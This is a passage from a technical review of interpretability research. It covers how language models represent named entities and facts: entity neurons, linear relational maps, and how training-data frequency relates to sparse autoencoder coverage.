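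The 63.3% is probably too high, because the researchers tried nine strengths from 1 to 200 for each entity and kept the best one. High strengths push the activation far outside its normal range. If m is 0.5 and v is 3, a strength of 1 gives the normal value of 3, and a strength of 200 gives 500.5. The nine tries don't explain the whole result, though. If a wrong neuron had a 1.8% chance of success at each strength, and the tries were independent, it would succeed on only about 15% of questions.

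Yona and colleagues mention another weakness of the measure. A neuron that makes all words connected with Obama more probable could put "Michelle" among the top five answers without specifically helping the model retrieve his spouse's name. With only two questions per entity, the test can hardly distinguish this from real retrieval. A more informative test would ask about many attributes of the same entity and check that each question gets its own answer.

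The best evidence that the neurons respond to more than a string of letters is that the search often finds the same neuron when a name is written differently. Most misspellings and variants of "Barack Obama" led to the same neuron in layer 2. The abbreviation "FBI" and its full form shared a neuron, and so did "Paris" in several languages and scripts. A neuron that ranked first in the search by chance would be very unlikely to rank first again for a different spelling.

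### Results in other models

The results are much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 models. The table shows how many of the 200 candidates passed the suppression test in each model, and how many of those also passed a version of the injection test. That version required injecting up to five neurons to restore at least 30% of the probability the answer has when the name is present, and to clearly beat both controls.

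| Model | Passed suppression | Also passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral 7B | 40 | 5 |

In the last four models, the search found the same neuron for only 30–50% of the alternative forms of a name. In OLMo-7B, suppressing a neuron also reduced recall for the control entity, so the effect was less selective than in Qwen2.5-7B.

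The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B had the same top neuron as the base model for 190 of the 200 entities, so instruction tuning left the neurons largely unchanged. This isn't an independent replication, because the instruction-tuned model started from the base model's parameters. Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same series, is a better test. The comparison between Obama and Trump was noisy in that model, and Yona and colleagues instead show one between London and Paris, which separated more cleanly.

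They suggest that differences in training data might explain why Qwen2.5-7B stands out. Alternatively, all these models may represent popular entities, but most of the models may spread each representation over many neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

### How specific the neurons are

The search returns a candidate neuron for every name, even an invented one, because some neuron must have the highest score. Running the search on invented names would be a control for this. If "Michael Joordan" produced a top score as high as Barack Obama's, a high score would not be evidence that the model has learned about the entity. Yona and colleagues used unfamiliar names only as the reference point for the suppression test and did not report how those names rank. The suppression test can't replace this control because the model has no facts about an invented person that suppression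 could remove.

The score also compares an entity with generic fragments rather than with other entities. The fragments are read at their last token, which is often a word like "in", so a neuron that responded to every city could get a high score for Paris. Most cities in the sample got different neurons, which suggests that the neurons are more selective than that. But in the paper's full list, Japan shares a neuron with the Empire of Japan, Troy with Helen of Troy, and Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid.

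The two names in each of these pairs end in the same word, and the search reads activations at the last token of the name. A neuron that detects the word "Madrid" would therefore explain the third pair just as well as a neuron that represents the city. Mexico and New Mexico have different neurons, so the last word doesn't always decide the result. But the Madrid neuron passed the suppression test for both the city and the club, so passing does not show that a neuron is specific to one entity. Donald Trump is an easy control for Barack Obama. A control that shares part of the name, or many of the same facts, would be harder to pass.

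Ambiguous names cause a similar problem. The films *Up*, *Cars* and *Seven* all have neurons that passed, but a prompt such as "The origin of Up" does little to indicate that Up is a film. The search may therefore have found neurons for the words, although the later questions are about the films.

### Why rare entities need a different test

Yona and colleagues say that coverage is higher for popular entities, but their sample contains no rare ones, so they could not measure how coverage depends on frequency. A search found no follow-up work that varies frequency.

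Adding rare names to the same procedure would not be enough, because the suppression test can only detect a neuron if the model can recall facts about the entity. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that 52% of responses were correct for the most popular group of subjects and only 5% for the least popular. A rare entity could therefore fail the test even if it has a cell, because the model can't answer questions about it. Researchers could reduce this problem by giving the model a passage that leads up to the answer, as Calderon and colleagues did in their encoding test.

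Stability scores are also hard to compare between rare and popular names. The same paper cites earlier work finding that frequent entities tend to produce hidden states with larger norms. If every normalised activation were half as large for a rare name, the squared mean would fall to a quarter and the standard deviation to a half, so the score would be half as high. A fixed cut-off would find fewer cells for rare names even if their neurons responded just as consistently.

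### Knowledge neurons and their critics

Dai and colleagues had earlier proposed, in 2022, that "knowledge neurons" store individual facts, and searched for neurons that respond to different phrasings of the same fact. Entity cells are a broader idea, because one cell would help the model retrieve many facts about an entity.

*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested the earlier proposal by editing such neurons. The edits changed the relative probabilities of the right and wrong answers, but were often too weak to change the model's final answer. Editing two neurons in the same way also noticeably shifted whether the model used singular or plural forms after a determiner such as "this" or "these". The patterns did not exactly follow grammatical rules, and the paper attributes them to superficial cues such as how often words occur together. So a change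 in probability after an edit doesn't show that the neuron stores the fact.

This criticism also applies to the injection test for entity cells, where an injection counts as a success if the right answer is among the top five, even if a wrong answer is more probable. It applies less to the suppression test, which measures how much recall the model loses.

Other critics found that different questions about the same fact can activate different neurons, according to *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025). That paper also compared editing a model through neurons with editing it through the latents of sparse autoencoders. Editing through latents erased private information more effectively and did less damage to other facts. One would expect this if the model stores facts along directions that involve many neurons.

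The search for entity cells can also pick the wrong neuron. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) compared a ranking based on correlation with one based on interventions, in a task where the model had to find a computer's network address in its prompt. The two methods selected the same neuron in only one of five models. Although this task tests lookup in the prompt rather than recall from training, the search for entity cells also begins with a correlational ranking. The 69 candidates that failed the suppression test in Qwen2.5-7B may therefore include entities for which another neuron would have passed.

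### Fact Finding

*Fact Finding* (2023), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is the most detailed attempt to explain factual recall neuron by neuron. They studied how Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, gets from an athlete's name to the athlete's sport, using about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For athletes with two-token names, they reduced the process to five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons, which still gave the right sport 86% of the time.

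The simplest hypothesis was that single neurons recognise names. A ReLU neuron can do this by checking for both parts:

ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

A neuron that responds only to Michael Jordan would output 1 for "Michael Jordan" and 0 for "Michael Smith" or "Keith Jordan". Having one neuron per athlete would use up neurons quickly, so researchers also considered superposition, in which each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete has several neurons. Each of these neurons would take the tokens of a name as input and contribute to the recall of every fact the model has stored about that athlete.

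Google DeepMind found several kinds of evidence against this hypothesis:

- If each neuron worked directly from the name, the five layers would not need each other's results. But blocking the connections between them significantly reduced performance, especially the connections that start at layer 2.
- The same neurons should matter for every fact about an athlete. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled one neuron at a time. The neurons that mattered for one fact were mostly not those that mattered for another. The only two facts with a moderate correlation were both years, those of his NBA draft and an Olympic appearance.
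- The neurons that most directly affect the answer should combine the two parts of the name themselves. In the median case, only about 23% of the extra response to the full name arose in the neuron itself, so earlier layers had already done much of the combining.

The team then considered a two-stage process they called "hash and lookup". In the first stage, the model turns each name into a vector that has little in common with the vectors of similar names. In the second, neurons respond to the vectors of all the people who share an attribute, such as playing basketball.

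To see why the first stage might be useful, consider a neuron that reads only the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector. Its input w·x then satisfies

w·x(Michael Jordan) + w·x(Tim Duncan) = w·x(Michael Duncan) + w·x(Tim Jordan)

If both basketball players on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one of the made-up names on the right must exceed it too. Hashing would remove this constraint.

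The evidence was mixed. The MLP layers broke up much of the additive structure, but a pure hash would treat known and unknown names alike, and the model's MLP outputs were larger for known names. A simple classifier could also predict the sport increasingly well from one layer to the next, whereas with a pure hash its accuracy would have stayed at chance until the lookup began. The team concluded that the process might partly work by hash and lookup, a claim that is hard to disprove, and that they had mostly failed to explain the mechanism.

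One neuron was more active on the baseball player in 89% of pairs consisting of a baseball player and another athlete. Replacing its activation with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from about 85% to 75%. The neuron represents an attribute that many athletes share, and it does so imperfectly, since it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" on Wikipedia.

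*Fact Finding* makes it less likely that every famous person has a single neuron behind all the facts about them, but it doesn't directly contradict the results for Qwen2.5-7B. The models differ, and disabling a neuron is a milder intervention than reversing its output. The five layers also exclude the first two, where many of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B lie. A direct test would measure how an entity cell affects many separate facts in one model, as the team did for Michael Jordan.

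### Local access and distributed storage

Later evidence suggests that recalling a fact usually involves several layers. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest sets of layers that must process an entity's name before Llama 3.1 8B or Qwen3 8B can recall a fact about it. One of their examples is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model should complete with "German".

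They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the representation of "Angela Merkel" and still get "German", which was layer 9 in this example. They then tried to skip earlier layers by replacing the activations there with those from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. Skipping straight to layer 5 made the model answer "English", but skipping to layer 4 still gave "German", and from there they could skip to layer 8. They continued until they could not remove any of the remaining layers without losing the answer.

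For most facts, this set contained more than one layer, with gaps between them. Most facts also had at least one alternative set, usually longer and deeper in the model. If the model can use another route, suppressing a neuron it normally uses may have little effect. Some entities that have a cell may therefore fail the suppression test.

The method of Hochman and colleagues works on whole layers, so it doesn't show whether a layer relies on one neuron or thousands. Its results are compatible with Yona and colleagues' view that entity cells are access points to facts the model stores in a distributed way. On this view, a neuron in layer 2 might identify Angela Merkel, and several later layers might then supply her mother tongue. Researchers who found the neuron would know that the model recognises her, but not which facts it has stored about her.

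Small groups of neurons may also work together. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes a search through millions of prompts for neurons that repeatedly contribute to the model's output together. The search found groups that span several layers, including one that is necessary and sufficient for a common linguistic behaviour, but it left many prompts unexplained. A group used only for one obscure village would be hard to find this way, because the village might appear in too few prompts, if any, for its neurons to stand out.

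## Linear representations of facts and the frequency at which they form

To complete "Miles Davis plays the", a model must recognise the name and then get from its representation of Davis to the word "trumpet". The second step takes many nonlinear layers, but for some kinds of fact, a single linear map gives nearly the same result. These maps work best for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together in the training text, so frequency is related to a model's internal representations as well as to its answers.

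### From Miles Davis to the trumpet

In *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023) studied mainly GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They used a linear map, called a linear relational embedding (LRE), to approximate how the model gets from the subject of a relation to its object. Each relation, such as "plays the instrument", has its own LRE.

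In the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", the subject's hidden state s is the residual stream at the last token of "Miles Davis" in a middle layer. The model predicts "trumpet" from the final-layer vector o. The state s already contains several facts about Davis, such as his instrument and his birth in Alton, Illinois. The rest of the model acts as a function F that turns s into o, given the wording of the prompt.

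The researchers approximate F by its slope at s. For a function between vectors, the slope is a matrix called the Jacobian, J. Each entry gives the change in one coordinate of o per small change in one coordinate of s. For another musician with the hidden state s′,

F(s′) ≈ F(s) + J(s′ − s) = Js′ + (F(s) − Js)

They do this for eight musicians, each time putting the other seven and their instruments at the start of the prompt as examples. W is the average of the eight Jacobians, and b is the average of the eight offsets F(s) − Js. The map is then

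LRE(s) = βWs + b

The map should take the hidden state for the tuba player Carol Jantsch and produce an output that decodes to "tuba", without using the model's later layers. The factor β is needed because W underestimates how strongly the output depends on the subject. Hernandez and colleagues attribute this underestimate to the rescaling of vectors inside the model.

*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (Rohweder, Mülthaler et al., 2026) tested the two parts of the map, the subject term βWs and the offset, in OLMo 3 7B on 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city. The model named both cities correctly for every country, and the map for capitals reproduced 12 of the capitals. Replacing its subject term with the one from the map for largest cities still produced 12 capitals, but using the offset alone produced none. So the offset largely determines which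 relation the map computes, and the subject term supplies the information about the country.

### Faithfulness and causality

Researchers judge a map by two scores. One is *faithfulness*, the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model have the same most probable next token. A wrong answer from the map still counts toward this score if the model gives the same wrong answer.

*Causality* measures whether researchers can use the map in reverse to change the model's answer. Suppose they want the model to say that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They take the output vector o′ for a guitarist, such as Cat Stevens, and add the following vector to Davis's hidden state:

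Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is an approximate inverse of W that leaves out the directions in which W has little effect. The edit succeeds if "guitar" becomes the model's top prediction, and causality is the share of edits that succeed. Both scores use only the first token of the object.

Hernandez and colleagues tested 47 relations, using only facts that the model answered correctly. In GPT-J, the map was faithful for more than 60% of subjects in almost half of the relations. It did much worse on others, and they did not determine why.

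### The co-occurrence thresholds

Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, tested whether frequency explains the difference. They took 25 factual relations from the same dataset, with 10,488 different subjects and objects, and fitted maps in GPT-J and at eight checkpoints each of OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. The checkpoints ranged from 41 billion to 2 trillion training tokens. For the OLMo models, they counted how often each subject and object appeared together in a training sequence up to each checkpoint. For GPT-J, they had to use counts from whole documents, which are slightly higher.

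The main measure was causality, because faithfulness can be misleadingly high when a model gives the same answer to almost everything, as early checkpoints often do. Causality correlated with a relation's average co-occurrence count at r = 0.82. It correlated less strongly with the count of the subject alone (r = 0.66) or the object alone (r = 0.59).

The team treats average causality above 0.9 as almost perfectly linear. Models reached this level once subjects and objects occurred together in the training data about 1,000 times on average for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. The smallest model, OLMo-1B, required the most examples, but three models are too few to show that size affects the threshold.

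The stage of training made little difference. A pair reaches 1,000 co-occurrences in the first 41 billion tokens if it appears once every 41 million tokens, while over 2 trillion tokens it needs to appear only once every 2 billion. Relations with very common pairs already had good maps at the first checkpoint, when the model was far from fully trained. This suggests that the maps depend on exposure to particular facts and don't simply appear as the whole model improves.

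Merullo and colleagues report that some good linear maps also form below the thresholds, although they write in their conclusion that relations below a certain frequency will not have linear maps. Their data better support the weaker claim that relations above the thresholds consistently have good maps.

### Correct answers without a good map

The most striking exception is the relation between stars and their constellations. In OLMo-7B's training data, the stars and constellations on the list occur together only about 21 times on average. When the prompt starts with five examples, the final model names the right constellation for 84% of the stars, but the map's causality is 44%. For most relations, the two scores differ by no more than 11 points on average. Only the relation between products and the companies that make them, which is also infrequent, has a comparable gap.

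A model can therefore answer questions about a relation for which researchers find no good linear map. It is less clear that OLMo-7B has memorized each star's constellation, because a model that has learned the standard abbreviations can name the constellation of a star that was not in its training data. For example, the dataset includes the star "rho01 Cnc", and "Cnc" stands for Cancer. The count of 21 is also doubtful for such names, because a search for "rho01 Cnc" misses texts that use the name 55 Cancri for the same star.

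These names may be partly why the map works badly. When Rohweder and colleagues looked at what OLMo 3 7B associates with "rho01 Cnc", the top results included "machining" and "manufacturing", because CNC also stands for computerized numerical control. They put the name in a neutral sentence, whereas the maps use prompts with other stars as examples, which should make the intended meaning clearer. But a representation that mixes the two meanings is still a poor starting point for any map.

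Company CEOs are a cleaner case, since a company's name rarely indicates who runs it. GPT-J correctly named the CEOs of 69 companies, but none of the linear methods Hernandez and colleagues tried matched its answers for more than 6% of them. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that the model can't encode the answer linearly in a single layer because there are too many possible names. The faithfulness scores Rohweder and colleagues report for OLMo 3 7B are consistent with this explanation.

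| Relation | Subjects per object | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Athlete and sport | 63.6 | 95% |
| Country and capital | 1.0 | 88% |
| Star and constellation | 11.7 | 47% |
| Person and father | 1.0 | 7% |
| Company and CEO | 1.0 | 5% |

A relation can have a linear representation even when each subject has a separate answer, as with countries and their capitals. But there are far fewer countries than companies or people, and countries occur with their capitals much more often than most people do with their fathers. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the number of possible answers from that of the co-occurrence count.

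Conversely, a map can recover a fact that the model does not output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that repeated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then had it complete the same sentence. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time. When applied to the last mention of the subject ("England" in this example), the map ranked the true answer first in 54% of cases and among the top three in 71%. GPT-J could recall all of these facts without the distraction, so the result concerns suppressed answers rather than obscure knowledge.

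### Estimating frequency from a map

If better linear maps are associated with higher training frequency, researchers might use the maps to estimate how often a term appears in unpublished training data. Merullo and colleagues trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to make these estimates. One version used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave to the right answer. The other also used measures of the linear map's quality, including faithfulness and causality. They tested both versions on relations left out of the random forest's training.

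With the map measures, about 70% of estimates for OLMo-7B were within a factor of ten of the object's true count, roughly 30 percentage points more than without them. On average, the estimates were off by a factor of about 8, compared with about 67 without the measures.

A harder test is to fit the forest on one model and apply it to another with different training data. The table gives the share of estimates within a factor of ten.

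| Estimated count | Tested on | With map measures | Probability and accuracy only | Always guessing the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | GPT-J | 65% | 42% | 31% |
| Object | OLMo-7B | 49% | 41% | 41% |
| Subject with object | GPT-J | 76% | 66% | 57% |
| Subject with object | OLMo-7B | 68% | 60% | 67% |

The method works best for object counts in GPT-J. It also scores high on co-occurrence counts, but these cluster so closely that guessing the mean does almost as well.

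Some estimates were very good. The forest estimated 59 occurrences of Caroline Bright, the mother of Will Smith, and the true number was 48. The worst errors were much larger. For Boötes, the constellation that contains Arcturus, it estimated 974,550 occurrences, 346 times the true count of 2,817. Princess Diana occurs 27,094 times, but the forest estimated 5,826 occurrences when the subject was Prince William and 131 when it was Prince Harry, a 44-fold difference.

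An estimate that may be off by a factor of ten can distinguish a common name like Australia from a rare one like Caroline Bright, but it can't reliably distinguish a person who appears in five documents from one who appears in fifty. The researchers also excluded terms and pairs that occurred no more than once, so they did not test the method on the rarest ones.

### Averages and individual entities

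All the thresholds are averages over a relation, so a few common pairs can dominate them. Suppose a relation has 100 pairs, of which one occurs 91,000 times and the others 91 times each. The average is about 1,000, although 99 of the pairs are far below it. Real counts are similarly uneven, even for countries. Chan and colleagues found that mentions of 215 countries and territories in OLMo-2-13B's training data follow a Zipfian distribution with a long tail.

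A model may therefore represent a fact linearly even if that fact occurs fewer than 1,000 times. All subjects in a relation share one linear map, and common subject-object pairs may be enough to establish it. The same map could then work for a rare subject, provided the subject's hidden state contains the answer in the same form. Merullo and colleagues' results don't show how often this happens.

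Merullo and colleagues also don't show that frequency causes the maps to form. Testing this would require training models on altered data, which they considered too expensive, though Chan and colleagues did it for comparisons between countries. For eight relations about common sense, such as the outside colour of a fruit, the correlation with co-occurrence was only 0.42. Merullo and colleagues suspect that counting is less reliable for these relations, since a text can explain what a historian does without using the exact words on the list.

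A later check on OLMo 3 7B gave less clear results. Across 28 relations, Rohweder and colleagues found that faithfulness had a rank correlation of 0.46 with document counts for co-occurrence, 0.57 for the object alone and 0.14 for the subject alone. The two studies used different scores and somewhat different relations, so their results don't directly conflict. Faithfulness scores may be higher for relations with a few very common answers, which would raise the correlation with object counts. With only 28 relations, the difference between 0.46 and 0.57 could also easily be due to chance.

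Rohweder and colleagues found a better predictor of faithfulness in what the model associates with a name before it is asked a particular question. Using the neutral prompt "[name] is known for", they compared each subject with several others of the same type, such as a country with other countries. For each comparison, they multiplied the difference between the two hidden states by the Jacobian at the other subject. They averaged the results and used as a score how highly this average ranked the model's answer for a relation. The score correlated with faithfulness at 0.74, although it used no information about the relation. In six other models, the correlation was between 0.43 and 0.69. On this view, a map works when the answer is already prominent in the subject's representation.

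A model may confuse an obscure person with someone or something better known that has the same surname. For the actor Rolf Thommessen, the model's top association was the beginning of "whistleblowing", apparently because a law firm called Thommessen is known for its work in that area. For the actor Barry Sobel, the associations included "Jewish" and "Holocaust", which fit the rabbi Henry Sobel. When the map fails in such cases, the model may have represented a different entity.

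### More often linear, or easier to find

Merullo and colleagues ask whether common concepts are more often linear or just easier to find with current methods. An LRE uses only eight examples and assumes that the model's slope is similar for all subjects. If that assumption fails for rare names, the LRE will miss facts that a better linear map could recover.

Some evidence comes from probes, which are small models trained to predict a property from activations. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for each of 42 relations to predict the vector that the model uses to output the first token of the answer. They trained each probe on 80% of the subjects and tested it on the rest. They found a linear encoding of these vectors in all five models tested, although Hernandez and colleagues had reported none. On Wikipedia facts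 that the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first in 53–55% of cases, compared with 14–18% for always guessing the most common answer.

The same paper offers an explanation for such maps. In a small transformer trained on random facts about 4,096 subjects, each subject's vector became approximately a sum of vectors for its attributes, and a separate linear map could recover each attribute. This structure let the model store the facts in fewer dimensions. With 16 facts per subject, it needed at most 128 dimensions to learn them all, but at least 512 when the researchers fixed the subject vectors at random values. All facts in the experiment were equally common, so the results do not predict what happens to rare ones.

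Valer, Gresele and colleagues (2026), in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, also found linear structure that the LRE method missed. They trained a probe to match the model's probabilities for a small set of answers. They tested it on properties of sentences, such as tense and truthfulness, not on facts about entities.

Both studies suggest that the LRE method underestimates how much is linear, but neither compares common with rare entities. Ravfogel and colleagues built their main dataset by asking Claude for well-known examples. Another probe, in *LUMOS* (2026), distinguishes correct from incorrect answers using the hidden state after the answer. Researchers could apply it to entities grouped by frequency, but because the prompt already contains the answer, it would measure whether the model recognises a fact, not whether it can recall the fact from the entity's name alone.

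A probe can also guess a fact from the name alone, and this weakness matters more for rare people. It might learn that Italian surnames usually go with Italy, and then correctly place an Italian about whom the model has stored nothing. In the tests by Ravfogel and colleagues, the score for people was already 0.44 before the first layer had processed the name, and it reached 0.69 at the best layer. The score is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second. A test on invented names would show how much a probe can infer from the name itself.

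The test of 22 countries by Rohweder and colleagues is the closest thing to a comparison by frequency. Nine of the countries came from the original dataset, and the team added 13 that are rarer in text. The map reproduced the capital for seven of the nine but only five of the 13, and the numbers for largest cities were the same. Some of its wrong answers were the country's own name or a famous city associated with it, such as Paris for Morocco. A difference this large in this direction would occur by chance about 8% of the time, so the evidence is weak. But the model itself answered correctly for all 22 countries, so missing knowledge cannot explain the map's failures. A probe trained on many countries and tested on the same 13 could show whether their capitals are linearly encoded.

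## Which entities have a dictionary feature: the measurements

Searches for entity cells and linear maps start with a particular entity or relation. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), researchers train a dictionary without a list of concepts and check afterwards which concepts have a latent. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton et al., Anthropic, May 2024; on arXiv since May 2026) briefly reports such a check for three dictionaries of Claude 3 Sonnet. The results are still the main evidence on how a dictionary's coverage depends on frequency.

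### From a name to a match

Templeton and colleagues wanted to know how completely the dictionaries cover a family of concepts, such as the world's major cities. They searched for each concept in three steps:

1. They gave Claude 3 Sonnet a short prompt ending with the name, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and recorded which latents were active on the last token.
2. They took the five most active latents and had Claude 3 Sonnet write an explanation of what each one responds to.
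3. A human rater read the five explanations. The concept counted as covered if an explanation singled out the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the latent responds to.

For example, "mentions of mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" would not count as a match for Feynman. It would just barely count if "especially" replaced "such as". Most cases were clearer, but a match can depend on the wording of a machine-written sentence.

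The rule is more lenient because it accepts latents that cover only part of a concept, so a latent for Parisian restaurants could count as a match for Paris. Without this allowance, coverage might fall as dictionaries grow, because larger dictionaries often split a latent into several narrower ones, as happened with San Francisco.

However, the rule does not count a broad latent as a match for the narrower entities it covers. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing dictionaries, lists a latent in Google's Gemma 2 9B with the explanation "references to London, including its neighborhoods and notable locations". This latent would count as a match for London but not for Camden, even if it activates whenever a text mentions Camden.

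### Boroughs, elements and other lists

In the largest dictionary, 60% of London's 32 boroughs (about 19) have a latent. Claude 3 Sonnet could name tens of streets in many of the boroughs, so missing knowledge does not explain why the rest have none. Templeton and colleagues take this as a sign that the model contains many more features than they found, although the model could also represent some boroughs by combining more general features.

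The same dictionary had latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio, two San Francisco sites much smaller than a London borough. Frequency may explain this, because films and travel guides often mention Alcatraz. The paper gives no frequencies for the boroughs, so it doesn't show whether the 13 or so without a latent are the ones mentioned least often.

For chemical elements, the team counted how often each name appears in a sample of text similar to the SAE's training data. Elements with many mentions almost always had a latent, while those with few or none did not.

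They then extended the comparison to 100–200 concepts in each of four categories: elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They chose concepts with a wide range of frequencies, preferring those with a single-word name that has few other common meanings. In all four categories, larger dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and the frequency a concept needed to have a latent was roughly the same across categories.

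### One over the number of alive latents

For each dictionary, Templeton and colleagues looked for the frequency above which a concept is more likely than not to have a latent. This threshold was always slightly below 1/N, where N is the number of alive latents. The values of N and 1/N in the table are calculated from the reported shares of dead latents.

| Dictionary | Dead latents | Alive latents (N) | 1/N, as mentions per billion tokens |
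|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 2% | 1.0 million | 970 |
| 4M | 35% | 2.7 million | 370 |
| 34M | 65% | 12 million | 85 |

The thresholds are therefore a little lower than the figures in the last column, perhaps about 80 mentions per billion tokens for the largest dictionary.

The team also plotted coverage against N × p, where p is a concept's frequency. The curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided, forming an S-shape on a logarithmic scale. For example, a vegetable mentioned 200 times per billion tokens has an N × p of 0.2 in the smallest dictionary, 0.5 in the middle one and 2.3 in the largest, so only the largest is clearly likely to have a latent for it. Because the curve rises gradually, a concept slightly to either side of the threshold may or may not have a latent.

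If the pattern continues, a concept that occurs once per billion tokens would need a dictionary with about a billion alive latents, or nearly 3 billion latents in total if 65% were still dead. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest dictionary has only 11 times as many alive latents as the smallest, and a billion is 85 times as many as the largest has.

Memory alone would be a problem for a dictionary with a billion latents. According to *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), the encoder of a dictionary with 131,072 latents for Gemma 2 9B takes up about 0.9 gigabytes. At the same size per latent, the encoder and decoder of a billion-latent dictionary would each take up about 7 terabytes. Templeton and colleagues expect that finding all the features in every layer of Claude 3 Sonnet with their method would take much more compute than training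 the model did.

A name that occurs once per billion tokens is still far from the rarest, since it would appear 10,000 times in a training dataset of 10 trillion tokens. For a person mentioned only twice in that data, the same rule would require about 5 trillion alive latents.

### How exact the rule is

The close match between the threshold and 1/N depends on how the team counted alive latents and mentions. The team identified dead latents using a sample of 10 million tokens, in which a name with 85 mentions per billion tokens occurs 0.85 times on average. If mentions are spread randomly, a latent that responds only to this name has a 43% chance of being mistaken for a dead one because it never activates in the sample.

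The largest dictionary may therefore have more than 12 million working latents. In the extreme case where all 34 million work, 1/N would be 30 mentions per billion tokens, and the threshold of about 80 would be well above 1/N instead of slightly below it. The true error is probably smaller, because many latents respond to more than a name. Latents for countries, for example, often activate when a text describes the country. The smaller dictionaries are much less affected, since a name with 370 mentions per billion tokens has only about a 2% chance of being absent from the sample.

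The count of mentions is also approximate, because the team searched for each name with a space on either side. As they point out, this counts the verb "lead" as well as the metal. It also misses names followed by a comma or a full stop. If it missed a third of all mentions, a measured threshold of 80 would correspond to a true frequency of 120, which is above 1/N. Such errors affect all three dictionaries in much the same way, so they don't explain why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows. The evidence for that trend is therefore stronger than the evidence that the threshold lies just below 1/N.

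### Latents the search could miss

The rater saw only the five most active latents, although up to 300 were active on an average token. In "The physicist Richard Feynman", latents for physicists, Nobel laureates or surnames could fill all five places. If Feynman's own latent were the sixth most active, he would count as not covered.

The search also examined only the last token of the name, at the middle layer. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* (2025) tests how much of a name this token contains by training a single vector that prompts a model to write out an entity's name from its representation. The last token's representation at the middle layers was enough to produce the whole name for frequent entities but not for less common ones, although the models could copy the less common names almost perfectly when they had the context.

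The middle-layer activations that a dictionary is trained on may therefore contain less information about a rare entity at the last token of its name. This probably affects boroughs with long names. The last word of "Kensington and Chelsea" is also the name of a district and a football club, so the most active latents might represent those instead of the borough. Single-word names reduce this problem in the four-category comparison, but a long, rare word such as "praseodymium" is probably still split into several tokens.

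The comparison covers only unambiguous single words, which also excludes most of the entities that people want to find. The four categories contain no people, organisations or works of art. Personal names usually have at least two words, and many people share them. It is therefore an open question whether the same threshold applies to people, although the dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet have latents for Rosalind Franklin, Amelia Earhart and other famous individuals.

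Whether a concept has a latent can also depend on chance in training. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compares nine SAEs trained on the same data in the same order from different random starting points. It matches the latents of each pair of dictionaries and finds that some latents in one dictionary have no counterpart in any of the other eight. In tests on Pythia 160M, a small open model, dictionaries overlapped more after longer training and less when more latents could be active at once.

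Templeton and colleagues report only one dictionary of each size, so a borough without a latent might have had one in another run. If each independent run had a 50% chance of producing a latent for a borough, there would be a 75% chance of finding one in two dictionaries and a 94% chance in four. Searching more dictionaries could then raise coverage considerably without changing the model or the dictionary size.

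### Two frequencies that vary together

If a concept is rare in the pretraining data, the model may not form a feature for it. Even if it does, the SAE may not learn a latent for that feature if the concept is rare in the SAE's training data. Templeton and colleagues trained their SAEs on text very similar to the model's pretraining data, so the same concepts were rare in both. They say it is unclear how much each frequency matters.

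All three dictionaries come from the same model, so comparing them helps show whether a missing feature is absent from the model or only from the dictionary. If a vegetable has a latent in the largest dictionary but not in the smallest, the smallest must have missed a feature that the model has. Many concepts with between 80 and 970 mentions per billion tokens fall into this group. The model itself may have no feature for concepts that all three dictionaries lack.

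Even for the concepts that only the smaller dictionaries lack, it is unclear whether the frequency that matters is the one in the model's pretraining data or the one in the SAE's training data. The model may represent concepts more strongly if they are common in its pretraining data, and an SAE with a small dictionary might then favour them regardless of how often they appear in its own training data. The three SAEs also differ in more than dictionary size. The largest was probably trained on more text, because the team's scaling laws recommend more training steps as well as more latents when more compute is available.

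*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, describes coverage as a separate source of failure, because an SAE recovers a concept less reliably when it is absent or extremely rare in the SAE's own training activations. The survey also warns that a new type of SAE can seem better than an older one only because its training data include more examples of the concepts in the test. The survey's account of coverage is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet comes from the SAE's data.

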